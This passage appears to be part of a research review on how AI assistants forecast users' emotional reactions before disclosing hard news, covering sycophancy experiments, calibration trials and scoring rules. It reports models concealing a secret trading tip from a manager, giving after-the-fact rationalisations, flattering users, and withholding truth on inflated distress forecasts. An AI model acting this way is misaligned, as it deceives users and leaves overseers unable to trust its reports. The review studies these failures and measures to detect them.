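These faults can pass into the assistants that developers train with simulators. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of a small assistant against different simulators, then asked 283 people to compare the results. Training against a model that merely played a user made no detectable difference. People preferred the trained assistant to the original 51% of the time, even though the language models that judged its conversations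 with the simulator had given it rising scores during training. Training against a simulator that had learned from real users' messages raised the preference to 58%.

### Too much emotion in one task, too little in another

If models always exaggerated emotion, a developer could scale their forecasts down. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, found exaggeration when they compared 1,017 people with 4,068 simulated players run on four models. Each player watched someone divide 30 points with another person, and could give up some of their own points to wipe out the divider's earnings. Players also rated their feelings from −100 to 100.

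After unfair splits, the models reported feelings 19 to 48 points more negative than people did. They also punished more often, and even a split of 16 to 14 was enough to trigger punishment, whereas people punished more as the split became more unfair. The models' reported feelings were too closely tied to their actions. The correlation between how good they felt and whether they punished was −0.73 for OpenAI's o3-mini, but only −0.19 for people. Similarly, the climate change beliefs of Li and Ji's simulated participants predicted their tree planting too well.

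People punished somewhat more when they had to rate their emotions, and three of the four models showed a larger increase than people did. An assistant that first predicts that someone will be terrified, and then predicts what she will do, may therefore overestimate both her terror and its effect on her actions. However, the models included GPT-3.5 and early DeepSeek versions, which are now old.

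Another simulation made the opposite error. In *Modeling Event-Conditioned Emotional Expression Response with LLM Agents* (Marigliano, Carragher and Carley, 2026), 537 simulated Americans and Canadians reacted to events such as the US Supreme Court's decision to overturn Roe v. Wade, which had protected the right to abortion. Their reactions followed several patterns in real Facebook data, but they expressed less anger than the real users, just as the simulated customers showed too little frustration.

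The two kinds of study measured different things. Clicking an angry face on Facebook is public, and people who don't care about a story don't click at all, whereas everyone in the fairness game had to give a number. The models and instructions differed too. The results show only that the direction of the error varies with the task, so an assistant can't correct its forecast of a patient's distress by always adding or always subtracting the same amount.

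### Agents built from what one person has said

An obvious remedy is to give the model more information about the person. Park, Zou and colleagues do this in *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*, a working paper listed by Stanford. Their agents are built from what people say about themselves, for example in interviews or surveys. The usual simulation imitates a general description, such as "a 39-year-old with a college education". An agent that imitates one particular woman could draw on the fact that she put off her last two screenings, or that her sister always drives her to the hospital.

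How much the interview adds depends on the comparison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman gives the same answer to 80% of survey questions when she repeats the survey two weeks later. Guessing the most popular answer to every question matches her 55% of the time, and an agent built from her interview matches her 70% of the time. The agent's rate is 88% of her own, but that figure overstates what the interview adds, because the popular-answer guesses, which use no information about her, reach 69%. The interview adds 15 of the 25 percentage points between the guessing rate and her own.

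A model that predicts a person's survey answers well might not predict how she will react to bad news. The survey measures opinions she already holds, but the model has to predict how the news will change her. She may not know this herself. People underestimate how well they will cope, so if she says in an interview that a cancer diagnosis would destroy her, a model that imitates her faithfully will repeat her mistake. Records of how she took earlier bad news would probably be more useful than her own predictions.

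Short descriptions of the user help a little. Zhou and colleagues cite work by Dou and colleagues (2025) in which simulators with user profiles agreed better with human evaluations. Suh and colleagues gave their role-playing simulator traits such as impatience, drawn at random from a list. Assistants trained with this simulator improved but still did worse than the one trained with the simulator that had learned from real messages.

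More information about a user can also make a model more agreeable. Kelley and Riedl (2026) point out in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* that a model that has information about someone's personality and preferences can tailor its agreement to that person. According to Penn State's *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report*, storing details about a user during long conversations can make a chatbot more likely to mirror that user's views. The patient's history might therefore help an assistant predict what will frighten her, but also make it less likely to tell her.

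### When the forecaster is also the speaker

An assistant that forecasts a patient's reaction also writes the message she will react to, so its wording affects the outcome it is forecasting. If it forecasts her reaction only to a blunt message, it may say nothing even when a kinder explanation would have done less harm than silence.

The relevant figure for telling her is the forecast for the best wording available:

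harm of telling = min over wordings w of E[harm | w]

An assistant can overestimate the risk of severe distress by considering only clumsy wordings, or underestimate it by trying many wordings and believing the most favourable forecast. Suppose, for illustration, that ten wordings all carry a 35% risk, and that each forecast has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The lowest of the ten forecasts will average about 20%. The assistant should therefore pick a wording first and then get a fresh forecast for it, preferably from a different model.

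The forecast can also cause the reaction it predicts. An assistant that expects a patient to panic may write that it would prefer her doctor to discuss the finding, and she may reasonably conclude that the finding is terrible. Her distress would then seem to confirm that she couldn't cope with the truth, even though she was reacting to the evasion.

Training may also have made the assistant more likely to avoid upsetting her. Developers train assistants partly on human judgements of which answer is better, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. Fortune (2026) quotes a 2024 Anthropic paper that calls sycophancy, or excessive agreement and flattery, "likely driven in part by human preference judgments". If a model has learned that displeased users mean low scores, it might treat displeasure as a serious harm even when the user would be better off hearing the answer.

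A model might flatter a patient for different reasons. It might correctly forecast that the truth will annoy her, but count her annoyance as harm. Better forecasting wouldn't fix that mistake. Or it might overestimate how distressed she would be, which is a forecasting error. Evidence that a model flatters people doesn't show which mistake it is making.

### What people liked and what helped them

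Experiments on agreeable chatbots show why a user's approval is a poor measure of her interests. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*). When members of a Reddit forum had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models still sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

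They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. Those who got the endorsing chatbot rated its answers 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale, trusted it more, and were about 13% more inclined to use it again. They also felt about 1 point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

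Less willingness to apologise is not always bad. Nobody heard the other side of these conflicts, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The other two experiments are clearer because participants imagined themselves in disputes that the Reddit community had already judged against them. The endorsing answers reduced their willingness to repair the relationship by 28% and 21%. All of these figures measure intentions, and the researchers didn't check whether anyone made peace.

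Disagreeing with participants lowered the perceived quality of the answers modestly, by half a point. As far as an difference that small can show, an assistant that predicted outrage would have been wrong about most of the 800 participants. One of the experiments also compared a warm, human-sounding style with a neutral one and found no significant difference in how much the answers changed people's judgements. Friendliness did not seem to blunt the effect of an unwelcome opinion, which is mildly encouraging for kind wording.

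Cheng and colleagues had wanted a neutral chatbot for comparison but left it out because people often took neutral answers as approval. An assistant that says nothing about a user's mistake may therefore seem to approve of it. For example, if a user asks whether he treated his brother fairly and the answer discusses only how stressful family disputes are, he may well take that as a yes. In an exploratory analysis, the endorsing answers were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so part of their influence may have come from that omission.

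*맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes another experiment, by Hall and Hart, in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their views, a chatbot that challenged them, or a popular model in its default state. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again, but they felt they learned more from the challenging one and wrote longer, more developed replies to it. The default model had much the same effects as the validating one.

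People can feel they have learned something when they haven't, and a long reply might come from someone defending himself. Hall and Hart's measures show that challenged people wrote more, and perhaps thought more, but not that anyone's relationship improved.

Three experiments by Rathje and colleagues, reported by PsyPost, suggest that an assistant might be able to keep much of what people like about sycophantic chatbots without misleading them. Talking to sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Participants tended to see these chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. In the third experiment, people's enjoyment came mainly from validation, while the shift in their attitudes came mainly from hearing one-sided facts. An assistant could therefore acknowledge a patient's fear, which she will probably welcome, and still give her all the facts.

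Giving both sides may not reduce trust either. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), a balanced chatbot had the highest average trust rating, at 5.49, compared with 5.17 for one that reinforced the user's opinion and 4.56 for one that opposed it. Some people in the opposing group praised the chatbot's reasoning, and a few found it pushy. The groups were small (two people made up 7% of the opposing group, so it had fewer than 30), and the gap between the balanced and reinforcing chatbots could easily be chance. Opposition doesn't always reduce trust, since Costello and colleagues found that trust in AI rose even after a model had argued against people's conspiracy theories.

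Some harms of agreeable AI appear too late for end-of-chat ratings to capture, so a model trained only on those ratings would miss them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran five studies with 3,075 participants, one of which lasted three weeks. They found that sycophantic AI made dealing with other people feel harder and less rewarding.

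### Concealment from someone who doesn't know

Besides approval, a model's choice of what to say might depend on whether concealment could work. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested this with two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each played an automated trader that had bought shares after receiving a secret tip about a merger. A manager called Amy then asked yes-or-no questions about the trade. In one version Amy did not know what had prompted the trade, and in the other she had already seen the tip. The model's answers did not affect the trader's profits.

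Shkolnikov did not wait to see which answer each model gave. He read off the probabilities that it assigned to the concealing answer, P(D), and the truthful one, P(T), and calculated

q = P(D) / (P(D) + P(T))

For example, if the model gave the concealing answer a probability of 0.3 and the truthful one 0.6, q would be 0.33. Keeping Amy uninformed increased the average q by 33 percentage points in Gemma and by 13 in Qwen.

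The question's wording had a large effect that these averages don't show. Amy's ignorance raised q by 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when admitting the tip meant answering "yes", but by only 8 points and 1 point when it meant answering "no". If the increases came simply from a tendency to keep the tip from Amy, the wording should have mattered much less.

Part of the result could also have a less sinister explanation, which is that a reminder in the text made the truthful answer more likely. The version in which Amy knew about the tip included a statement that someone had told the trader about the merger before it was public, which is nearly the answer to the question. A follow-up experiment on the wording of Amy's beliefs was inconclusive.

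The experiment concerns admitting to misconduct and does not involve Amy's feelings. Even a much cleaner version would not show that a model's compassion is false, because kindness also depends on what the listener knows. Someone who keeps quiet about a friend's diagnosis to spare her pain has no reason to do so once her doctor has told her. To distinguish concern for the listener from concern for the speaker, researchers would have to change what the speaker stands to gain while keeping the listener's position the same.

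### Distinguishing a sincere forecast from a rationalisation

An assistant that withholds the truth from someone may explain that "she would have panicked". That may be a sincere forecast of harm that helped cause the decision, or a rationalisation produced afterwards to fit it. The two can look identical from the outside.

Shkolnikov shows how easily a model can produce reasons after the fact. He told models to secretly choose one of ten numbers and reply only that they had done so. They had not settled on a particular number at that point, and when he later asked which one they had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten. The models then gave explanations that fitted whichever number had come up at random. An assistant's explanation of why it withheld something is therefore weak evidence about its reasons. A developer would do better to record the forecast before the assistant decides,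 or to get it from a separate copy that doesn't know the decision.

A sincere forecast should also stay the same when only the speaker's interests change. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* compares a model's answers to the same question with and without a mistaken belief from the user, so that errors the model would have made anyway cancel out. Researchers could adapt this comparison to reaction forecasts by describing the same patient and biopsy report twice, adding in one version that she will rate the assistant afterwards. The rating doesn't make cancer more frightening, so if the forecast probability of panic rises from 20% to 35% in that version, something other than the patient's likely reaction caused the increase.

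A harder case is one in which the truth embarrasses the assistant, for example because it told her last week that the lump was harmless. She may really be more upset to hear of the mistake from the assistant that made it, so researchers would need to subtract the real difference:

self-serving shift = (F_own − F_other) − (R_own − R_other)

F is the forecast rate of distress, R is the rate among real patients, and the labels show whether this assistant or a different one made the mistake. If the forecasts are 45% for this assistant and 25% for a different one, and the real rates are 30% and 25%, the forecasts differ by 20 points and the real rates by 5. The forecasts therefore overstate the difference by 15 points.

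Researchers could also test whether the forecast affects the decision by giving the assistant good evidence that patients like this one usually take the news calmly. If its forecast falls from 60% to 15% but it still withholds the result and offers a new reason, the forecast was probably not why it stayed silent. Shkolnikov tried something similar by telling the trader to maximise returns. This made Gemma 12 points more inclined to conceal the tip when concealment protected the profits, but also 3 points more inclined when concealment would forfeit them, which is not what a model pursuing profit should do. He treats this comparison as exploratory because the models didn't reliably register how the payoffs worked.

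A model could pass such tests and still make biased forecasts. If training has taught it to overestimate everyone's distress, its forecasts will be equally inflated with and without the rating form, and only a comparison with real reactions would reveal the error. Cheng and colleagues, like Hall and Hart, measured how people reacted to chatbots, not what reactions the chatbots predicted. Shkolnikov measured which answer the models favoured but never asked them to predict how Amy would react to it. None of these studies tested whether a model's forecasts become more pessimistic when staying silent benefits the model, so direct evidence of self-serving forecasts is still missing.

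## How to measure calibration when only one outcome is seen

If an assistant stays silent whenever it predicts that the truth will cause harm, those predictions can't be checked against what happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it estimates a 60% chance that each of 100 patients will panic if it explains their test results, when the true rate is 10%. It stays silent with all of them. Ninety would have taken the explanation calmly, but the assistant's records show no mistakes because they contain no reactions to an explanation.

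Telling a few patients at random would expose the error quickly. Suppose the assistant picks ten of the hundred by lot, explains their results, and one of them panics. If the true rate were 60%, the probability of seeing one panic or none would be

0.4¹⁰ + 10 × 0.6 × 0.4⁹ ≈ 0.0017

or 0.17%. With a true rate of 10% it would be 74%. Ten patients can't show much more than this, since one panic in ten is compatible with any true rate from about 0.3% to 45%. The test also has a price. Had the forecast been right, about six of the ten would have panicked.

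*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) studied the same difficulty in bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant will return for a hearing only if the judge releases him. The defendants who stay in jail are not a random sample, because judges jail the ones they consider risky.

Disclosure is harder to study than bail or lending because a patient who gets no explanation can still panic. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working for a small-loans company that had repayment records only for the applicants its staff had approved, a problem known as selective labels. The company had only one unknown outcome to predict, since an applicant who gets no loan can't default on it. Each patient has two possible outcomes, one if told and one if not, and only one of them is ever seen. *Ground(less)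 Truth* (2023) treats the missing outcome, Holland's fundamental problem, as separate from selective labels. A developer could get rid of selective labels by having the assistant tell every patient, but still wouldn't know how many would have panicked without being told.

### What existing records can show

Statisticians often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to the kinds of people it underrepresents. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that such corrections often fail with selective labels, even when the records include everything the decision-maker knew. If an assistant never tells patients whose forecast risk is above 50%, reweighting can't correct the sample because the records contain nobody above 50%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective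 Labels* (2026) gives exact answers only when every kind of case had some chance of either decision and nothing outside the records influenced both the decision and the outcome. Otherwise it gives upper and lower limits.

Such limits are easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose an assistant explained results to 60 of 100 patients, and 3 of those 60 reacted badly. If it had told all 100, the rate of bad reactions would have been between 3%, if none of the other 40 reacted badly, and 43%, if all of them did. The gap between the limits equals the share of patients who were not told, so the assistant's error rate can be estimated fairly precisely only if it rarely withholds results. D'Amour describes more refined limits of this kind, which Ben-Michael and colleagues developed for AI systems that advise on bail.

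Developers can learn more if different versions of an assistant withhold the truth at different rates. Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, called contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Imagine that a company randomly assigns 100 patients to each of two versions, a lenient one that tells 90 of them the truth and a stricter one that tells 60. To test a new forecasting model, researchers take the lenient version's 90, remove the 30 to whom the new model gives the highest risk, and count the bad reactions among the remaining 60. If 3 of them reacted badly, compared with 5 of the 60 told by the stricter version, the new model is better than the stricter version at choosing whom not to tell. But researchers still can't learn how the 10 patients whom even the lenient version didn't tell would have reacted, or whether withholding the truth would have helped the 30.

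De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest filling in some of the missing outcomes by relying on agreement between experts. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes the method as assuming that a case would have turned out badly if several decision-makers consistently reject cases of that kind. This might be reasonable for doctors who have seen many such cases go wrong. With an AI assistant, it would mean assuming that the forecasts are accurate, which is what researchers are trying to test. Ten copies of one model will usually agree, and a hospital's staff may all share the same excessive fear of upsetting people.

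### A test protocol

A direct test of calibration needs the AI's forecast for each option, recorded before one is chosen at random. For example, a hospital assistant that explains test results could be tested this way.

1. Clinicians and an ethics committee choose replies that they would accept for any patient in the trial. One might explain the finding at once and give a number to call. Another might say openly that the doctor will explain it the next morning. Patients agree in advance to receive either, and anyone for whom only one reply is acceptable stays out of the trial.
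2. Researchers fix the wording, or the rules by which the assistant will write it. They also register which outcomes they will measure, when they will do so and what counts as a bad reaction. With twenty outcomes to choose from afterwards, they could probably find one on which telling seemed to backfire.
3. The model forecasts each outcome under each reply. For one patient it might give a 12% chance of a missed appointment if it explains now and 9% if it waits. Researchers store these numbers where neither the patient nor the program that writes the reply can read them.
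4. A computer picks the reply at random, with a known probability that it also records.
5. Researchers follow up that evening, a week later and three months later, with the same questions for both groups. The questions must not give away the news, as "How worried are you about your cancer?" would.
6. Researchers score each forecast against the outcomes of patients who got the reply it was for. They then compare the predicted difference between the replies with the measured difference.

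Some patients assigned to wait will paste their results into another assistant that evening. Researchers should still count them in the waiting group, because people who seek answers may be more anxious than the rest, and moving them would bias the comparison. Other patients will stop replying to the researchers, perhaps because the news upset them, which would bring back the problem of selective labels. Researchers can at least check clinic records to see whether those patients kept their appointments.

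D'Amour points out that such comparisons assume the outcome depends only on the decision, not on how it was made. A patient might be angry to learn that a computer randomly chose when her biopsy would be explained to her. Researchers can't hide this procedure from her because the trial needs her consent, so patients in a trial may react somewhat differently from patients outside it.

### Weighting the outcomes

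If each patient has an even chance of getting the explanation, researchers can simply compare the two groups. A cautious developer might prefer to explain results less often to patients with high forecasts. Researchers can correct for this with inverse-probability weighting, which counts a patient more heavily when the reply she got was an unlikely one for her. Let W be 1 if she gets the explanation and 0 if she doesn't, and let π be her probability of getting it. As before, Y is 1 if she misses her appointment. Her score is

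WY/π − (1 − W)Y/(1 − π)

*Calibration Error for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Xu and Yadlowsky, 2022) explains that the average of these scores is an unbiased estimate of the average treatment effect. An invented trial with 1,000 patients shows why the weights matter.

| Patients | Chance of an explanation | Missed appointments with one | Missed appointments without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 with low forecasts | 90% | 18 of 450 | 1 of 50 |
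| 500 with high forecasts | 20% | 20 of 100 | 72 of 400 |

Explaining raises missed appointments by 2 percentage points in both rows. But if researchers combine the rows, 6.9% of patients with an explanation missed their appointments, compared with 16.2% of those without. The explanation seems to reduce missed appointments only because the assistant mostly gave it to patients who were likely to attend anyway. Weighting gives (18/0.9 + 20/0.2)/1,000 = 12% with an explanation and (1/0.1 + 72/0.8)/1,000 = 10% without, the same 2-point increase as in each row.

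Lopsided probabilities make the estimate less precise. The one patient in the table who had a low forecast, got no explanation and missed her appointment counts as ten people. If a second patient with a low forecast and no explanation had missed hers, the estimated effect would have fallen from 2 points to 1. When the probability of a reply is zero, the formula divides by zero, and no weighting can replace the missing outcomes.

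### Calibration of predicted effects

No patient has a visible treatment effect to compare with her forecast, but a group of patients does. Xu and Yadlowsky define a predicted effect as calibrated when

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | predicted effect = δ] = δ

In words, among all the patients for whom the model predicts that explaining will raise the risk by 5 points, it does raise the risk by 5 points on average. Researchers can check this by sorting patients by predicted effect, dividing them into groups and measuring the effect in each. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023) did so with four groups in a field experiment on reminding students to renew their financial aid. Here is an invented version for 8,000 patients, with 1,000 getting each reply in each group:

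| Group, by predicted effect | Average predicted effect (points) | Missed with explanation | Missed without | Measured effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 0 | 6% | 7% | −1 |
| Second quarter | 3 | 8% | 7% | 1 |
| Third quarter | 6 | 11% | 9% | 2 |
| Highest quarter | 15 | 16% | 12% | 4 |

The model puts the groups in the right order but exaggerates the harm about fourfold. Xu and Yadlowsky note that flexible models often overstate the size of effects because they fit chance patterns in their training data as if they were real differences between people. The measured effects in the table have standard errors of 1.1 to 1.5 points, so the true effect in the last row, measured at 4 points, could easily be 2 or 6 but is very unlikely to be 15.

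Chance also makes good models look miscalibrated. If a group's measured effect has a standard error of 1.5 points, the squared gap between that measurement and a perfect forecast will average 1.5² = 2.25. Squared gaps can't cancel out, so adding more groups of the same size doesn't help. Xu and Yadlowsky remove most of this bias by comparing each person's outcome with a group average that leaves that person out.

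The choice of groups is arbitrary too. Sadatsafavi, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Non-parametric assessment of the calibration of individualized treatment effects*, avoid grouping by ordering patients from smallest to largest predicted effect and keeping a running total of the prediction errors. If the forecasts are calibrated, the total fluctuates around zero. A steady climb or fall means the model is wrong in the same direction throughout, and a hump means its predictions are too extreme at both ends.

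With any of these methods, a developer could find no significant miscalibration by running a trial too small to detect it. Xu and Yadlowsky therefore recommend reversing the usual test, so that the starting assumption is that the calibration error is too large for practical use and the trial must provide enough evidence to reject that assumption.

Even a model that passes may be wrong about individuals. Suppose the explanation raises the risk by 12 points for half of a group and lowers it by 8 points for the other half. A forecast of a 2-point rise for everyone is perfectly calibrated, but an assistant that withheld the explanation because of that forecast would be wrong about half the group. Calibration within every possible subgroup would solve this, but Sadatsafavi and colleagues cite arguments that nobody can achieve it.

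### How many people a test needs

Ten patients were enough to discredit a forecast of 60% because it was wrong by 50 points. Most questions about disclosure involve much smaller differences. To distinguish a rate p₁ in one group from a rate p₂ in the other, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists. For bad reactions in 4% of patients who get an explanation and 2% of those who don't, the formula gives about 1,140 people in each group, or 2,280 in all. To detect a 2-point effect separately in each of four groups, as a calibration check would have to, researchers would need about 9,100.

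The number of people needed rises steeply as the difference shrinks. Telling 3% from 2% takes about 3,820 people in each group, while telling 40% from 20% takes about 80. A trial can therefore measure a common reaction such as moderate distress with far fewer people than it needs for missed appointments. The gravest outcomes are too rare to measure in a practical trial. With the invented suicide rates used earlier for the week after a cancer diagnosis, 40 in a million compared with 4, each group would need roughly a quarter of a million people.

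### Correcting a model with a small human sample

Simulated effects need correcting before a language model replaces most of the human patients in a study, even though simulating thousands of patients costs very little. Hullman and colleagues cite a study by Cui and colleagues of 156 experiments, in which language models produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant among people. A model with this fault would predict harm from many harmless disclosures.

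The correction is simple. Researchers run the experiment on a small number of people, have the model predict the same people's responses, and use the gap to adjust the estimate from the full simulation:

corrected effect = model's effect for everyone + (human effect in the sample − model's effect in the sample)

Suppose a model predicts that an explanation will raise missed appointments by 6 points across 10,000 simulated patients. For a sample of real patients, the model predicts an increase of 5 points, but the actual increase is 2. The corrected estimate is 6 + (2 − 5) = 3 points.

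*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* tested this on experiments in which people made foreign-policy decisions. Using 25% of the human answers halved the error in GPT-4o's estimates for individuals, as mentioned earlier, from 0.224 to 0.112. Using 50% and 75% cut it to 0.065 and 0.038. Some of this improvement was inevitable, because the researchers measured the error against the full human sample, and three-quarters of a sample will resemble the whole whatever the model adds.

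The model's predictions added little to the accuracy of the human answers. In a separate analysis with 25% of the human answers, the average error was 0.086 using those answers alone and 0.085 with the best use of the model's predictions, which gave them only about an eighth of their full weight. The full correction had an error of 0.100, worse than ignoring the model. When the human sample overrepresented certain kinds of people, adding the model's predictions reduced the error in only 40.7% of trials and increased it on average. The model also missed all six differences found in the human data between how different kinds of people responded, and predicted eleven that were not found there.

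A model did somewhat better at predicting clicks. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) used 417 experiments in which the website Upworthy randomly showed visitors one of two headlines for the same article, one of them phrased as a question. Questions lowered the share of visitors who clicked by 0.116 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini predicted a drop of 0.045 points, or 39% of the real effect. Adjusting its predictions with a flexible statistical model, trained on predicted and real clicks, raised the predicted drop to 0.079 points. The remaining gap was small enough to be chance, though the adjusted estimate was still a third too low.

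The raw model understated this effect, whereas GPT-4 had overstated the effects in the *Nature* study about twofold. A developer who halved every forecast because of that study would have made the headline predictions worse. Persson and colleagues also warn that a correction that works on old treatments can fail on a new one. For example, a correction learned from how patients respond to different explanations of cholesterol results may not apply to a biopsy. They advise running a human pilot, and making it larger when more people will be affected, a wrong decision would do more harm, or the new treatment is less like the old ones.

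Models are safer as an aid to a trial that already randomises people. Xu and Yadlowsky describe a version of the weighted score that starts from the model's predicted effect for a patient and then adds her prediction error, weighted as before:

m₁ − m₀ + [(W − π) / (π(1 − π))] × (Y − m)

Here m₁ and m₀ are the model's forecasts with and without the explanation, and m is whichever forecast matches the reply she got. Good forecasts make the estimate more precise by leaving less variation unexplained, and bad ones don't bias it, because with known probabilities the errors cancel out on average. *Efficient Randomized Experiments Using Foundation Models* (De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues, 2025) combines several models this way and gives less weight to those that don't help. It matched the precision of the standard method with up to 20% fewer participants. A 20% reduction would bring the 1,140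 people in each group down to about 910. *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* (2025) reports similar gains with another such method. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (Van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) extends the idea to trials that have predictions for everyone but measure outcomes for only some, and helps researchers decide how to divide a budget between predictions and measured outcomes.

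### When the forecast decides the action

The Brier score rewards honest forecasts only if someone will observe the outcome whatever the forecast is. That condition fails when the forecast determines what the assistant does. If an assistant forecasts a 90% risk of panic and therefore stays silent, no one learns whether the person would have panicked at the truth, so no one can score the forecast.

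*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues) illustrates the problem with a manager who has to hire one of two developers and pays experts for improving the forecasts of whether each would finish on time. The current forecasts are 60% for A and 80% for B. An expert who thinks A's figure should be 70% and agrees with B's can earn money only by correcting the forecast for A, and only if the manager hires A. The expert therefore does best by claiming that B is hopeless, and the manager hires A, the worse developer.

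*Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, shows that an accuracy score can also favour actions with predictable results over actions with good ones. Suppose an assistant forecasts whether a patient will understand her diagnosis a week later. In this invented example, 60% of patients understand it if the assistant explains it, and 2% do if it says nothing. A forecast that gives these true probabilities has an expected Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 in the first case and 0.02 × 0.98 ≈ 0.02 in the second. Lower scores are better, so training the assistant on this score would teach it to say nothing, because the result is easier to predict when patients are left uninformed.

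Randomisation repairs this. Chen and colleagues have the decision-maker choose by lot, with probabilities that may depend on the forecasts, and divide the score for the chosen action by its probability. If the assistant explains a result with probability 0.1 and stays silent with probability 0.9, and the expected Brier scores for the two forecasts are B₁ and B₀, the expected total is

0.1 × (B₁/0.1) + 0.9 × (B₀/0.9) = B₁ + B₀

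The probabilities cancel out, as in inverse-probability weighting. The forecaster can't improve its expected score by influencing the decision, so it does best by making both forecasts honest.

Chen and colleagues prove that this works only if every action has some chance of being taken. The chance can be small, but scores for rarely taken actions must then be weighted heavily. If the assistant explains only 1% of the results it would rather withhold, each of those scores counts a hundredfold, and a few unusual patients could dominate its training. As the probability approaches zero, the largest possible payment to the forecaster grows without limit.

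The repair also assumes that the forecaster has no stake in which action the decision-maker takes. An assistant whose training has rewarded it for avoiding displeasure may have learned to favour silence, and could give forecasts that lead to silence even when they lower its accuracy score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules for forecasters with a stake in the decision, but a developer would need some idea of how large the stake is to use them.

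If randomising is impossible, a developer can still reward good recommendations. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a scoring rule can then give an expert a strict incentive to recommend the best action and to state truthfully how good its results will be on average. The rule can't do the same for more detailed forecasts of those results. In effect, the decision-maker gives the expert shares in the project. The assistant's reward would depend on how well patients do, so it would no longer gain from keeping them ignorant. But it would also have no strict incentive to give an honest probability of panic, and the developer would need a better measure of patients' welfare than their approval.

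*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) offers another way to avoid choosing actions at random, by having two or more forecasters compete for a fixed total score. A forecaster no longer gains by making the outcome more predictable, because that helps its rivals equally. In theory, this makes honest forecasts the best strategy even when the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best. But honest forecasts can still be wrong. Two models with similar training could both mistakenly predict that most patients will panic, and the assistant would then stay silent without anyone discovering the mistake.

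### Forecasts that cause their own outcome

A forecast can also change the reaction it predicts. For example, an assistant that expects a patient to panic may write an evasive reply that alarms them. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study such forecasts in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, and count a forecast as honest if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once the forecast has had its influence.

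Suppose the assistant's forecast F of the probability that a patient will panic affects its tone, so that the true probability becomes 0.1 + 0.5F. Only a forecast of 20% matches the resulting probability, since 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2. Its expected Brier score is 0.16. A forecast of 0% is wrong, because 10% of patients will still panic, but it has a better (lower) expected score of 0.10. Scoring the assistant on accuracy would therefore push it towards false reassurance, which in this example happens to calm people.

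With more nervous patients, the incentive is reversed. If the probability of panic is 0.4 + 0.5F, the honest forecast is 80%, again with a score of 0.16. The assistant gets the best possible score, 0.10, by forecasting 100%, which makes 90% of its patients panic. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the forecast with the best score is almost never the honest one. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common. For events with two possible outcomes, they can design scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to the honest one as they like, provided the forecast's influence is limited, but this is impossible with three or more outcomes.

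There may also be more than one honest forecast. In one example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers withdraw their money if it predicts one. In this model, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be perfectly calibrated, because publishing any of them would make a run that likely. Calibration therefore gives the newspaper no reason to prefer the 10% forecast, which saves the bank. The protocol avoids these problems by fixing the wording in advance and hiding the forecast from both the patient and the program that writes to her.

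A forecast can also come true because of the decision it leads to. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives palliative radiotherapy only to the cancer patients with the longest predicted survival. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond best to radiotherapy, so these patients now die sooner, and the model distinguishes shorter-lived from longer-lived patients even better than before.

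The same thing could happen with explanations. Suppose an assistant has been explaining results to everyone, and 15% of anxious patients and 5% of calm ones miss their appointments. A model learns these rates, and the developer responds by having the assistant stop explaining results to anxious patients. Now 25% of them miss their appointments. The wider gap between the groups makes the model better at ranking patients, so anyone who monitored only discrimination would call the change a success. The model's forecast of 15% is now too low. If the developer updates the model with the new records, its forecast will rise to 25% and it will be calibrated again, but the higher risk will look like a stronger reason not to explain results to anxious patients.

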